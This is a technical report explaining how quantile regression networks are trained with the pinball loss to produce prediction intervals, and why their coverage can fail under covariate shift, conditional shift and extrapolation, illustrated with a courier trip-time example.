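# Quantile regression networks: training them to give prediction intervals, and why the intervals can fail on new datasets

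## Prediction intervals, coverage and what makes a dataset new

A quantile regression network predicts several quantiles of a numerical outcome, whereas an ordinary regression network predicts a single value. A low quantile and a high one form a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Such intervals are useful when the size of a possible error matters as much as the prediction itself. They often contain the outcome at the stated rate on data like the training data, but fail to do so on data from other sources.

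### Quantiles and the intervals they form

Take a courier firm that wants to predict how many minutes a trip will take. The input x is whatever the firm knows beforehand, such as the distance, and the outcome Y is the trip time. Trips with the same x do not all take equally long, so Y has a whole distribution at each x. The conditional quantile at level τ, written q_τ(x), is the value that Y falls below with probability τ, given x:

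$$P(Y \le q_\tau(x) \mid X = x) = \tau$$

At τ = 0.5 this is the median. (If the distribution has jumps and no value fits exactly, statisticians take the smallest value at which the probability reaches τ.)

Suppose that for one x the trip times follow a normal distribution with mean 10 minutes and standard deviation 2 minutes. The 90% quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, which is 12.56 minutes here, and by symmetry the 10% quantile is 7.44 minutes. One trip in ten is shorter than 7.44 minutes and one in ten is longer than 12.56, so [7.44, 12.56] is a prediction interval with a nominal level of 80%. In general, an interval with nominal level 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile, and here α = 0.2.

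A prediction interval is a range for a single new outcome, such as the next trip time, unlike a confidence interval, which is a range for an unknown average. After 100 trips the firm could give an 80% confidence interval for the mean trip time of about [9.74, 10.26]. With more trips, this interval would shrink towards zero width, but the prediction interval would not, because more data doesn't make the next trip less variable.

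In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978) took the minimisation problem that gives the quantiles of a sample and generalised it to linear models with inputs. The quantity to minimise is now usually called the pinball loss. Boscovich, Laplace and Edgeworth had all worked on regression by absolute errors, which gives the median, but Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, knows of nobody before the mid-1970s who thought other quantiles worth modelling. Taylor replaced the linear model with a neural network in *A Quantile Regression Neural Network Approach to Estimating the Conditional Density* (2000), a study of exchange-rate returns over several periods. The method is useful in finance because Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a small stated probability, is itself a quantile. Taylor compared the network's quantiles with those from GARCH models,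 a standard family of models for changing volatility, and concluded that the network was a useful alternative.

### Coverage on average and coverage at one input

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If a method's 80% intervals contain only 65% of the outcomes, they undercover, and anyone who relies on them will be overconfident. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) define coverage as a probability over inputs and outcomes together, and call a method valid if its coverage is at least the nominal level.

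Coverage in this sense is marginal, which means it averages over all inputs. Conditional coverage holds the input fixed and averages only over the outcome. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case rather than on average.

Conditional coverage can differ greatly from marginal coverage. Suppose half of the firm's trips are in quiet hours and half in the rush hour. Both kinds average 10 minutes, but the standard deviation is 1 minute in quiet hours and 3 minutes in the rush hour. A method that gives the interval [7.44, 12.56] for every trip covers 99% of the quiet trips and 61% of the rush-hour trips, so its marginal coverage is the intended 80%. A method that gives the right quantiles for each hour has intervals of [8.72, 11.28] in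 quiet hours and [6.16, 13.84] in the rush hour, and covers 80% of both kinds of trip.

Conditional coverage is preferable, but no method can guarantee it with useful intervals unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that a procedure which guarantees it for every distribution, from a finite sample, must give intervals of infinite expected length whenever the distribution is not discrete. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) discusses this result and notes that with only a marginal guarantee, entire subgroups of patients may get inaccurate predictions. A quantile network is meant to give conditional coverage, since it estimates quantiles separately for each input, but it does so only as far as those estimates are right.

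### Why coverage alone is a poor goal

An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity covers every outcome but gives the firm no useful information. Dewolf and colleagues use this case to argue that a method should also be judged on how informative its intervals are, and they choose the simplest measure, average width. A method can even reach exactly 80% coverage without using the data, by giving a random 80% of trips the infinite interval and the rest an empty one.

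The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, puts width and misses into one number. For an interval [l, u] with nominal level 1 − α and an outcome y it is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\ 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\ 0)$$

and lower is better. At the 80% level 2/α is 10, so each minute by which the interval misses costs ten points. With the interval [7.44, 12.56], a trip of 11 minutes scores just the width, 5.12, and a trip of 14 minutes scores 5.12 + 10 × 1.44 = 19.52. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasts that scores 80% intervals this way, describes the two faults that the score punishes as "cowardice" (wide intervals) and "recklessness" (tight ones that miss).

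Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that with a penalty of this size the score is proper, so a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by reporting anything other than the true quantiles. (They write the score with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.) For the running example, with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the expected scores are as follows.

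| Interval | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [9, 11] | 2.00 | 38% | 9.91 |
| [8, 12] | 4.00 | 68% | 7.33 |
| [7.44, 12.56] | 5.12 | 80% | 7.02 |
| [6, 14] | 8.00 | 95% | 8.34 |
| [0, 20] | 20.00 | almost 100% | 20.00 |

The true quantiles get the best score, but the score changes rather little near them. Coverage of the interval [8, 12] is 12 percentage points below its nominal level, yet the interval scores only about 4% worse than the best one. The score is therefore good for choosing between methods but not very sensitive to moderate undercoverage, so it makes sense to report coverage next to it.

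Excessive width, however, clearly raises the score. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) applied the score to 95% confidence intervals and found that a worst-case bound with guaranteed full coverage scored above 10, while the best valid method scored below 0.3.

Choosing the narrowest intervals among those with the right coverage can select the wrong method. In the courier example, this rule barely distinguishes the method that ignores the hour from the one that uses it. Both have an average width of 5.13 minutes before rounding and practically the same marginal coverage, but their expected interval scores are 8.42 and 7.02 respectively. Gneiting and Raftery ran a simulation in which the rule picks the wrong method. They generated a long series in which the spread of the next value depends on the current one, and compared three kinds of 95%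 interval over 100,000 forecasts. All three had coverage very close to 95%. The narrowest, with an average width of 3.79, came from a formula that minimises expected width subject to correct coverage. These intervals achieve their low average width by shrinking to a single point exactly when the next value is most uncertain. Intervals from the true conditional quantiles were wider, at 4.00, and had the best interval score. Intervals that ignored the current value were the widest and scored worst.

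The score is hard to compare across datasets because it is in the units of the outcome, and noisier outcomes raise it even for a perfect forecaster. The best achievable expected score is 3.51 for the quiet trips and 10.53 for the rush-hour trips. A worse score on a new dataset may therefore mean worse intervals or just a noisier outcome, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations. The score can still be used to compare two methods on the same new dataset, and *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends proper scores such as this one for data on which the usual coverage guarantees no longer apply.

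### Noise in the outcome and ignorance about it

Trip times are uncertain partly because traffic lights and doorbells are unpredictable. This noise in the outcome itself is called aleatoric uncertainty. There is also epistemic uncertainty, because the firm has seen a limited number of trips and may be wrong about the distribution. More data would reduce this second kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody might give even odds in both cases, but they could settle the question about the word by looking it up in a dictionary.

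A conditional quantile describes only aleatoric uncertainty, because it is a property of the distribution of Y given x. A forecaster who knew that distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty at that x, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out for classification, but the outcome would be just as noisy. A real network only estimates the quantile, and its interval does not allow for the error in that estimate. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 2 minutes and the network gets the interval's width right, but its limited training data leave the centre off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes. The distance between outcome and centre then has a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes, because the variances, 4 and 2.25, add. Over many such networks, intervals of ±2.56 minutes cover about 69% of trips, and reaching 80% would take ±3.20 minutes.

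Researchers broadly agree that quantile regression captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. *CLEAR* (2025) lists it among the ways to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, also use quantiles for aleatoric uncertainty, and build a separate detector for epistemic uncertainty. The detector is a set of small functions trained to output zero on all the training data, so a clearly non-zero output flags an unfamiliar input. Adjusting the intervals afterwards on held-out data does not by itself account for epistemic uncertainty. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which predicts how materials respond to loads, acknowledges that its adjusted intervals still cover only aleatoric uncertainty. Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, show on a toy problem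 that adjusted quantile intervals can be about as wide where training points are scarce as they are elsewhere, and so look overconfident there, even though their marginal coverage is correct.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual account of this division contains contradictions and proposes a replacement. Hüllermeier and Waegeman keep the division but concede that where it falls depends on the set-up. If the firm starts recording the hour of each trip, some of what used to be noise becomes predictable, but the network has more to learn from the same number of trips. A narrow version of the distinction is enough for quantile networks. Once the inputs, the outcome and the source data are fixed, the spread of the outcome is distinct from the error in the estimated quantile, and the interval shows only the spread.

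### What makes a dataset new

A network is trained and calibrated on source data, then used on target data. The standard justification for expecting the same coverage on both is exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. If a new trip is exchangeable with 99 earlier ones, it is as likely as any of the 100 to be the slowest, and it has a 10% chance of being among the ten slowest. Past errors are then a fair guide to the next one. Conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using held-out labelled data, relies on exchangeability for its guarantee of marginal coverage.

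In this report, a dataset is new when its cases are not exchangeable with the source data. This can happen in several ways, some more harmful than others.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the outcome still depends on them in the same way. Suppose the firm wins a contract with a chain of restaurants and most of its trips now fall in the rush hour. The streets are no slower at any given hour, and the source data contain plenty of rush-hour trips, so the two datasets overlap. Intervals built from the exact conditional quantiles would keep their coverage, but the coverage of the method that always gives [7.44, 12.56] would fall from 80% towards 61% as the share of rush-hour trips grows.

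Conditional shift means that the same input now leads to a different distribution of outcomes. For example, the city closes a bridge, and the trip that used to take 10 minutes on average now takes 13, with the same standard deviation of 2. The old interval [7.44, 12.56] now covers only 41% of such trips, even if the network learned the old quantiles perfectly. The distances and hours in the order book look the same as before, so the firm can't detect the change until it records new trip times.

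Extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside the range of the source data. For example, the firm has never delivered further than 5 kilometres and now accepts an order 12 kilometres away. If long trips follow the same pattern as short ones, this is a covariate shift without overlap, but the firm has no data on long trips to check whether they do. The network will still output an interval for 12 kilometres, but the interval's width depends on how the fitted function happens to continue beyond the data.

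The largest change is a new task with a different outcome, such as predicting how long a technician will need to fix a washing machine when the firm opens a repair service. The inputs are different, and the old quantiles describe a different quantity. Zero-shot use, meaning use on a dataset without any training on it, is a serious option here only for a network already trained on many different datasets.

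Real datasets usually differ in several of these ways at once. A firm that opens in a second city may find that long trips are more common there, that trips of any given distance take longer, and that a few trips cover distances it has never served.

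## Training a network with the pinball loss

A network that minimises squared errors learns the conditional mean, because the mean of a distribution is the value with the smallest expected squared error. A quantile network can have the same architecture and needs only a different loss, one whose expected value is smallest at a quantile.

### The loss and its minimum

For an outcome y, a prediction q and a quantile level τ, the pinball loss is

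$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is a minute too low has a loss of 0.9, while one that is a minute too high has a loss of 0.1. This favors high predictions, but not arbitrarily high ones, because the loss still grows with the size of the error. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction. Plotted against the prediction q, the loss is a V with its point at q = y, and it is lopsided unless τ = 0.5.

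To find the minimum, fix the input and write F(q) for the probability that Y is at most q. The expected loss is

$$L(q) = \tau \int_q^\infty (y - q)\, dF(y) + (1 - \tau) \int_{-\infty}^q (q - y)\, dF(y)$$

If q rises slightly, the cost of every outcome above it falls at the rate τ, and the cost of every outcome below it grows at the rate 1 − τ. The derivative is therefore

$$L'(q) = -\tau\,(1 - F(q)) + (1 - \tau)\,F(q) = F(q) - \tau$$

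This slope is zero where F(q) = τ, so q is the τ-quantile. Since F never decreases, the slope is negative to the left of that point and positive to the right, so the point is a minimum. The minimum is unique if the outcome has positive density there, a condition that *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests* (2025) uses to prove that a tree-based alternative to quantile networks is consistent. If the distribution has a gap at level τ, every value in the gap is a minimum.

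The same thing happens in a sample. If the outcomes are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12, we can find a single prediction with the smallest total loss at τ = 0.7 by checking only the outcomes themselves, because the total loss is linear between neighbouring outcomes.

| Prediction | Cost of outcomes above | Cost of outcomes below | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 × (1 + 3 + 8) = 8.4 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 9.0 |
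| 5 | 0.7 × (2 + 7) = 6.3 | 0.3 × (3 + 1) = 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.3 × (5 + 3 + 2) = 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.3 × (10 + 8 + 7 + 5) = 9.0 | 9.0 |

The best prediction is 7, which is also the smallest value with at least 70% of the outcomes at or below it. If the largest outcome were 120 instead of 12, the best prediction would still be 7, but the mean would rise from 6 to 27.6.

### How the gradient balances the points

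A network with parameters θ predicts f_θ(x). The gradient of its average loss over n training points is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \big(\mathbf{1}\{y_i < f_\theta(x_i)\} - \tau\big)\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$$

The derivative of the pinball loss with respect to the prediction is 1 − τ for each outcome below the prediction and −τ for each outcome above it. If an outcome equals the prediction, any value between these two can be used. Suppose the courier firm's network currently predicts 12 minutes for the 90% quantile of trips whose times are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Of 100 such trips, about 84 are shorter than 12 minutes and contribute 84 × 0.1 = 8.4, while 16 are longer and contribute −16 × 0.9 = −14.4. The sum is negative, so a gradient descent step raises the prediction. At 12.56 minutes, about 90 trips are shorter and 10 are longer, so their contributions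 of 90 × 0.1 and −10 × 0.9 cancel.

An outcome's factor doesn't depend on how far the outcome lies from the prediction. A trip of an hour, perhaps because a driver forgot to log the delivery, counts as much as a trip of 13 minutes. Under squared error, its influence would grow in proportion to the distance. This makes training with the pinball loss robust to outliers, but it also means that training doesn't use information in the distances that could be useful if the distribution had a known shape.

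The gradient also explains why good coverage on the training data proves little. In most networks, the output layer adds a constant, called the bias, to the prediction. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the bias is the share of training outcomes below their predictions, minus τ. Once training has found the best bias, that share equals τ (apart from outcomes that lie exactly on the fitted curve), even if the rest of the network is poor.

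### Training, step by step

MathWorks' *Train Custom Quantile Neural Network* is a worked example with code. It uses 50,000 simulated points, each with one input between −1 and 1. The noise is normal, and its standard deviation falls from 0.74 to 0.10 as the input rises. The example uses 80% of the points for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

On real data, the outcome should first be standardized. The pinball gradient at the output always lies between −1 and 1, whatever the units. If the firm recorded seconds instead of minutes, the output would have to reach 754 instead of 12.56 with gradients of the same size. Subtracting the mean of the training outcomes and dividing by their standard deviation makes the target 1.28, and reversing these steps converts the prediction back to minutes. For positive, skewed outcomes, the logarithm is often better. An increasing transformation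 of the outcome transforms its quantiles in the same way, a fact that Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2025) build on in *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction*. The firm can therefore train on log minutes and exponentiate the two bounds without any correction, which would not work for a mean.

The output layer has one unit per quantile level, with no activation function after it, since a quantile can be any real number. The MathWorks network has two hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, for the levels 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, need only a lower and an upper quantile, and train one network with two outputs instead of two networks. The outputs then share most parameters, which saves computation. Sharing also makes statistical sense, because whatever makes trips slow tends to move all the quantiles.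 The estimate of a lower quantile can still end up above that of a higher one, and preventing this takes separate measures.

The loss for one training point is the sum of the pinball losses over the levels. In code, each term is the larger of τ(y − q) and (τ − 1)(y − q), which is the same function as above. The text of the MathWorks example describes the asymmetry the wrong way round, but its code is right. Unless each output has its own network, the weighting of the levels matters, because changing shared hidden layers to reduce the loss at one level can increase it at another. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, point out that the expected loss differs between levels even when all the quantiles are correct. In the running example it is 0.80 at the median and 0.21 at the 5% level, so the levels near the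 median dominate an unweighted sum. Brettin and Zanna weight each level by the inverse of its expected loss under a normal distribution, which gives the 5% level almost four times the weight of the median. This is a reasonable default for intervals, but equal weights are enough for just two symmetric levels, such as 0.1 and 0.9.

Training then runs through the data in minibatches, small random subsets whose average gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full one. Extreme quantile levels need larger batches. In a batch of 32 trips, about three on average lie above the true 90% quantile, but 72% of batches that size contain none above the 99% quantile. Most steps would then lower the 99% output a little and a few would raise it a lot. Lowering the learning rate during training reduces these swings. In *Quantile regression with ReLU Networks*, Madrid Padilla, Tansey and Chen (2020) used stochastic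 gradient descent with momentum, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and repeatedly halving it. MathWorks, with one input and 40,000 training points, has a small enough problem to use L-BFGS instead, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients.

Training a network until its training loss is as low as possible can make its intervals useless. If every input occurs only once, a flexible enough network can pass exactly through all the training outcomes at every quantile level, so that its training loss and the width of its intervals are both zero. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means periodically computing the pinball loss on the validation data and keeping the parameters that gave the lowest value. The MathWorks example checks every ten iterations. Validation loss is also the natural criterion for choosing the number of layers or the learning rate.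 Romano and colleagues instead choose such settings by the average length of the intervals, but they can do so only because they correct the coverage afterwards with held-out data. Without that correction, choosing by length would tend to select networks whose intervals are too narrow.

Regularisation helps avoid the same useless minimum by restricting the network. Two common methods are penalising large weights and using dropout, which switches off random units during training. Madrid Padilla and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1. If the penalty is so strong that only the output bias is free, the network predicts the quantiles of the pooled data for every input. The firm would then get the same interval for quiet and rush-hour trips, with the right coverage only on average.

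The method works well when data are plentiful and the problem is easy. MathWorks reports a test loss of 0.3481, summed over the five quantile levels. Because the data are simulated, one can calculate the expected loss of the true quantiles, which is 0.3475. The difference is well within the sampling error for 5,000 test points.

### Smoothing the kink

The pinball loss has no derivative at its kink, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. Plain gradient descent can still work, because a continuous outcome almost never equals its prediction exactly. Optimisers that use curvature are more likely to have trouble. However, MathWorks gets a nearly perfect fit using L-BFGS with the unsmoothed loss, so *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) goes too far in saying that the kink rules out such methods altogether.

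The simplest smoothed version replaces the kink with part of a parabola for errors smaller than some δ, as Huber's robust loss does for the absolute error. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* uses δ = 0.05. *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* (2019) says that earlier networks of this kind needed several optimisation runs with a shrinking δ, and uses a logistic function instead. The Huber version also has a zero second derivative outside the parabola. *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) gives this as its reason for using a version based on the arctangent. The problem is more serious for XGBoost than for networks because XGBoost, which fits a sequence of decision trees, needs second derivatives at every step.

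Convolution smoothing averages the loss over small shifts of the error. With a bell-shaped or other non-negative weighting function (a kernel) and a bandwidth h for the size of the shifts, the result is

$$\ell_h(u) = \int \rho_\tau(v)\, K_h(v - u)\, dv$$

where u is the outcome minus the prediction and ρ_τ(v) is the pinball loss of an error v. The smoothed loss remains convex. Minimising it amounts to estimating the quantile of the outcome plus some artificial noise of size h, so too large a bandwidth makes the intervals too wide. In the running example, a normal kernel with h = 1 minute moves the ideal 80% interval to [7.13, 12.87], which covers 85% of trips. The Huber version errs in the other direction. With δ = 1 minute its ideal interval is [7.78, 12.22], with a coverage of 73%. At δ = 0.05 on a standardised outcome the loss of coverage is less than one percentage point. What counts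 as a small δ or h depends on the spread of the outcome, which is another reason to scale it first.

In *ConquerNet*, Luo, Wu and Wu (2026) tested convolution smoothing on networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers and simulated data with heavy-tailed noise. With 1,000 training points the results were mixed, and the smoothed networks were often worse than the ordinary ones. With 10,000 points they were mostly better, and training took about 80% as long. The largest gain was at the 95% quantile, where the mean squared error fell from 0.39 to about 0.07. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the ordinary network's error in this setting was only 0.13 with half as much data, so a few failed training runs may dominate its average. On real data about body mass index, smoothing changed the pinball loss by less than 1%. Smoothing seems worth trying when training is unstable or the quantile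 levels are extreme, with the bandwidth chosen by validation loss, but it isn't required.

### The training loss is also a score

The pinball losses of the two ends of an interval add up to a multiple of its interval score. To see this, rewrite the loss of the lower bound l, at level α/2, and of the upper bound u, at level 1 − α/2:

$$\rho_{\alpha/2}(y, l) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(y - l) + \max(l - y,\, 0)$$

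$$\rho_{1-\alpha/2}(y, u) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(u - y) + \max(y - u,\, 0)$$

In the sum, y drops out of the first terms:

$$\rho_{\alpha/2}(y, l) + \rho_{1-\alpha/2}(y, u) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(u - l) + \max(l - y,\, 0) + \max(y - u,\, 0) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\, S$$

For a trip of 14 minutes and the interval [7.44, 12.56], the pinball loss is 0.1 × 6.56 = 0.656 for the lower bound and 0.9 × 1.44 = 1.296 for the upper bound. The sum is 1.952, a tenth of the interval score of 19.52. Training a network with these two outputs and equal weights on their losses therefore minimises the interval score on the training data.

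It also inherits that score's low sensitivity to moderate undercoverage, so two networks with almost the same validation loss can have quite different coverage.

With many levels, the total approaches a score for the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the squared distance between a predicted distribution function F and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and it equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels:

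$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2 dx = 2 \int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y, F^{-1}(\tau)\big)\, d\tau$$

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) uses a finite version of this for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, averaging the doubled losses over 23 quantiles. In the running example, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 1.13. Averaging over the 19 evenly spaced levels that Brettin and Zanna use gives 1.18. This is higher because those levels leave out the far tails, where the loss is smallest.

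Weighting all levels equally is a convention. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) notes that forecasters adopted it because the resulting score approximates the CRPS, not because it matches any decision in public health. When the costs of a decision are known, often only one level matters. If a unit of capacity costs C and a unit of unmet need costs L, the capacity that minimizes expected cost is the quantile of need at level 1 − C/L. Someone making such a decision should train and judge the network mainly at that level.

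### Predicting a mean and a variance instead

The main alternative is a network that outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) and treats the outcome as normal. Brettin and Zanna, who use such a network as a baseline, trace it to Nix and Weigend in 1994. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which up to a constant is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)}\right]$$

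The first term penalizes large variances, and the second penalizes small ones when the error is large. Each quantile is then μ + σz, where z is the standard normal quantile (1.28 at the 90% level). The quantiles can't cross, and the network needs only two outputs for any number of levels.

If the outcome is normally distributed at each input, the Gaussian method needs less data. For one fixed kind of trip and a large sample, estimating the 90% quantile directly takes about 1.6 times as many trips as calculating it from the estimated mean and standard deviation, for the same precision. At the 99% quantile it takes 3.8 times as many, because few trips are that long and the Gaussian method also uses the shorter ones.

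If the outcome isn't normally distributed, more data won't fix the Gaussian intervals. Suppose no trip can take less than 8 minutes and the delay beyond that is exponential with a mean of 2 minutes. The mean and standard deviation are still 10 and 2, so the Gaussian interval is still [7.44, 12.56]. It now covers 90% of trips instead of 80%, and all the trips outside it are slower than 12.56 minutes. The true 10% and 90% quantiles are 8.21 and 12.61, which make a narrower interval with the right coverage. The error is more serious further into the tail, where 3.6% of trips exceed the Gaussian 99% quantile of 14.65 minutes, instead of the intended 1%.

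Brettin and Zanna found that normal distributions around a nonlinear prediction described daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 weather stations fairly well, but for rainfall their quantile network was far better than the Gaussian one. Replacing the Gaussian with another distribution sometimes helps. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) compares quantile regression with a Gaussian network, which gives some probability to negative tree heights, and with a log-normal one, which does not. But the chosen distribution must have close to the right shape at every input.

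The two losses can also rank forecasts differently when the outcome is far from what was predicted. The Gaussian loss is a version of the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Bracher and colleagues compare one forecast with mean 60 and standard deviation 31 and another with mean 80 and standard deviation 27, for an outcome of 190. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its wider distribution makes 190 slightly less improbable. The second has the lower average pinball loss because its quantiles are closer to 190. Closeness is probably more useful to a hospital that must plan beds, but Bracher and colleagues consider the logarithmic score more appropriate where a single badly misjudged case has severe consequences.

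With enough data, the pinball loss works better than squared error when the noise has heavy tails. In simulations by Madrid Padilla and colleagues with infinite-variance noise and 10,000 training points, the squared error of the estimated median was 0.01 for a quantile network and 0.94 for a network that minimised squared errors. With milder noise and only 100 points, the quantile network did worse, with an error of 2.21 against 0.28. Dewolf and colleagues compared many interval methods and found that performance varied widely between datasets, which they attributed to violated assumptions. The Gaussian network is a good choice for small datasets with roughly normal noise, and the quantile network for larger datasets where the shape of the noise is unknown. When the choice is unclear, training both and comparing their interval scores on validation data takes little compute.

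### What theory guarantees

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. Madrid Padilla and colleagues credit White with the first such proof for quantile networks, in 1992, for networks with one hidden layer. They themselves prove how fast the error shrinks for deep networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. Up to logarithmic factors, the mean squared error of the estimated quantile falls like

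$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

where n is the number of training points, d the number of inputs and s the smoothness of the quantile function, roughly the number of derivatives it has. No method can do substantially better for all functions of that smoothness. With s = 2 and two inputs, halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data, and with ten inputs it takes 11 times as much. The prospects are better if the function is built up from simpler ones that each depend on few inputs, in which case those smaller numbers take the place of d.

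The proofs allow heavy-tailed noise but require the density near the quantile to stay above some positive value. Luo and colleagues explain that extreme quantiles are hard to learn because the error of any quantile estimate grows as that density shrinks. The theorems also describe the network with the lowest training loss in a class of sparse networks of a prescribed size, and gradient descent may not find that network. Even when the average error is small, errors at rare inputs can be large. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead bounds the largest error over all inputs, for networks with smooth activation functions. Romano and colleagues stress that results of this kind are asymptotic and do not guarantee coverage with a finite sample, and their own networks sometimes undercovered badly.

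All these results concern the distribution that supplied the training data. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) shows that under covariate shift, the bound on the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most √w if no input is more than w times as common in the target data as in the source data. When the share of rush-hour trips rises from 50% to 90%, w is 1.8 and the factor is 1.3. If only 1% of the source trips were in the rush hour, the factor would be 9.5. There is no bound for inputs that never occur in the source data. Under a conditional shift, the network converges to the wrong quantile. After the city closes the bridge, the 90% quantile of the affected trips is 15.56 minutes, but more training data from before the closure only bring the prediction closer to 12.56.

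## Choosing the quantile levels and keeping them in order

A network that produces one 80% interval needs only two outputs, at the levels 0.1 and 0.9. Often the same predictions serve several purposes. The courier firm may want 50% intervals for planning shifts and the 0.99 quantile for deciding which delivery times it can promise. Its network must then either output quantiles at a fixed list of levels or take the level as an input.

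### A fixed grid of levels

The MathWorks network has a fixed grid of five quantile levels, and some large pretrained forecasting networks also use a fixed grid. Quantiles at levels between the grid points require interpolation. Suppose the firm's network correctly outputs the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the running example, which are 7.44, 10 and 12.56 minutes, and the firm wants a 50% interval. Linear interpolation gives [8.40, 11.60], which covers 58% of trips.

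Estimating quantiles at levels beyond the grid is a bigger problem. If the firm extends the line from the median through the 90% quantile, it gets 13.14 minutes at the 99% level, but 5.8% of trips take longer than that, rather than 1%. A finer grid reduces the errors between levels but not beyond them, so the grid should include the lowest and highest levels that anyone will need.

### The level as an input

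Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz avoid the grid with what they call simultaneous quantile regression. They train a network f(x, τ) with a single output to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U(0,1)}\big[\rho_\tau(y_i, f(x_i, \tau))\big]$$

Nobody needs to calculate the expectation over τ, because random draws replace it:

1. Take a minibatch of training points.
2. For each point, draw a fresh level τ uniformly between 0 and 1.
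3. Feed the input and the level into the network, and compute the pinball loss at that level.
4. Take a gradient step on the average loss, then repeat with new points and new levels.

Training may use level τ = 0.93 for a trip in one pass through the data and τ = 0.27 for the same trip in the next. Because it weights all levels equally, training minimises the CRPS on the training data. To get an 80% interval, the firm runs the trained network at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9.

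The same idea appeared in reinforcement learning, where the outcome is the total future reward. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, first turn the level into a vector with the components

$$\phi_j(\tau) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{63} \cos(\pi i \tau)\, w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

and then multiply it, element by element, with the vector of features that the network computes from x. The product forces the level to interact with the features, although other ways of combining the two worked about as well. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* uses the same design in 2026 with 32 cosines.

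On 57 Atari games, the implicit quantile network reached a median score of 218% of the human level, compared with 193% for QR-DQN, an earlier system with a fixed grid. It needed half as much play to reach the same performance. Drawing eight quantile levels per update gave most of the long-run benefit. *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (2023) studied networks that learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a reward. It also found that giving the network the level as an input worked better than using a grid of 200 levels, at a similar running time. These results measure how well a system plays or generates objects, not whether its intervals have the right coverage.

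Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz measured the coverage of 95% intervals on eight standard regression datasets. Their network's average test coverage was between 92% and 95% on each dataset. A Gaussian network had similar coverage, with wider intervals on five datasets and narrower ones on two. Both results include only models whose validation coverage was between 92.5% and 97.5%, which makes both networks look somewhat better than they are.

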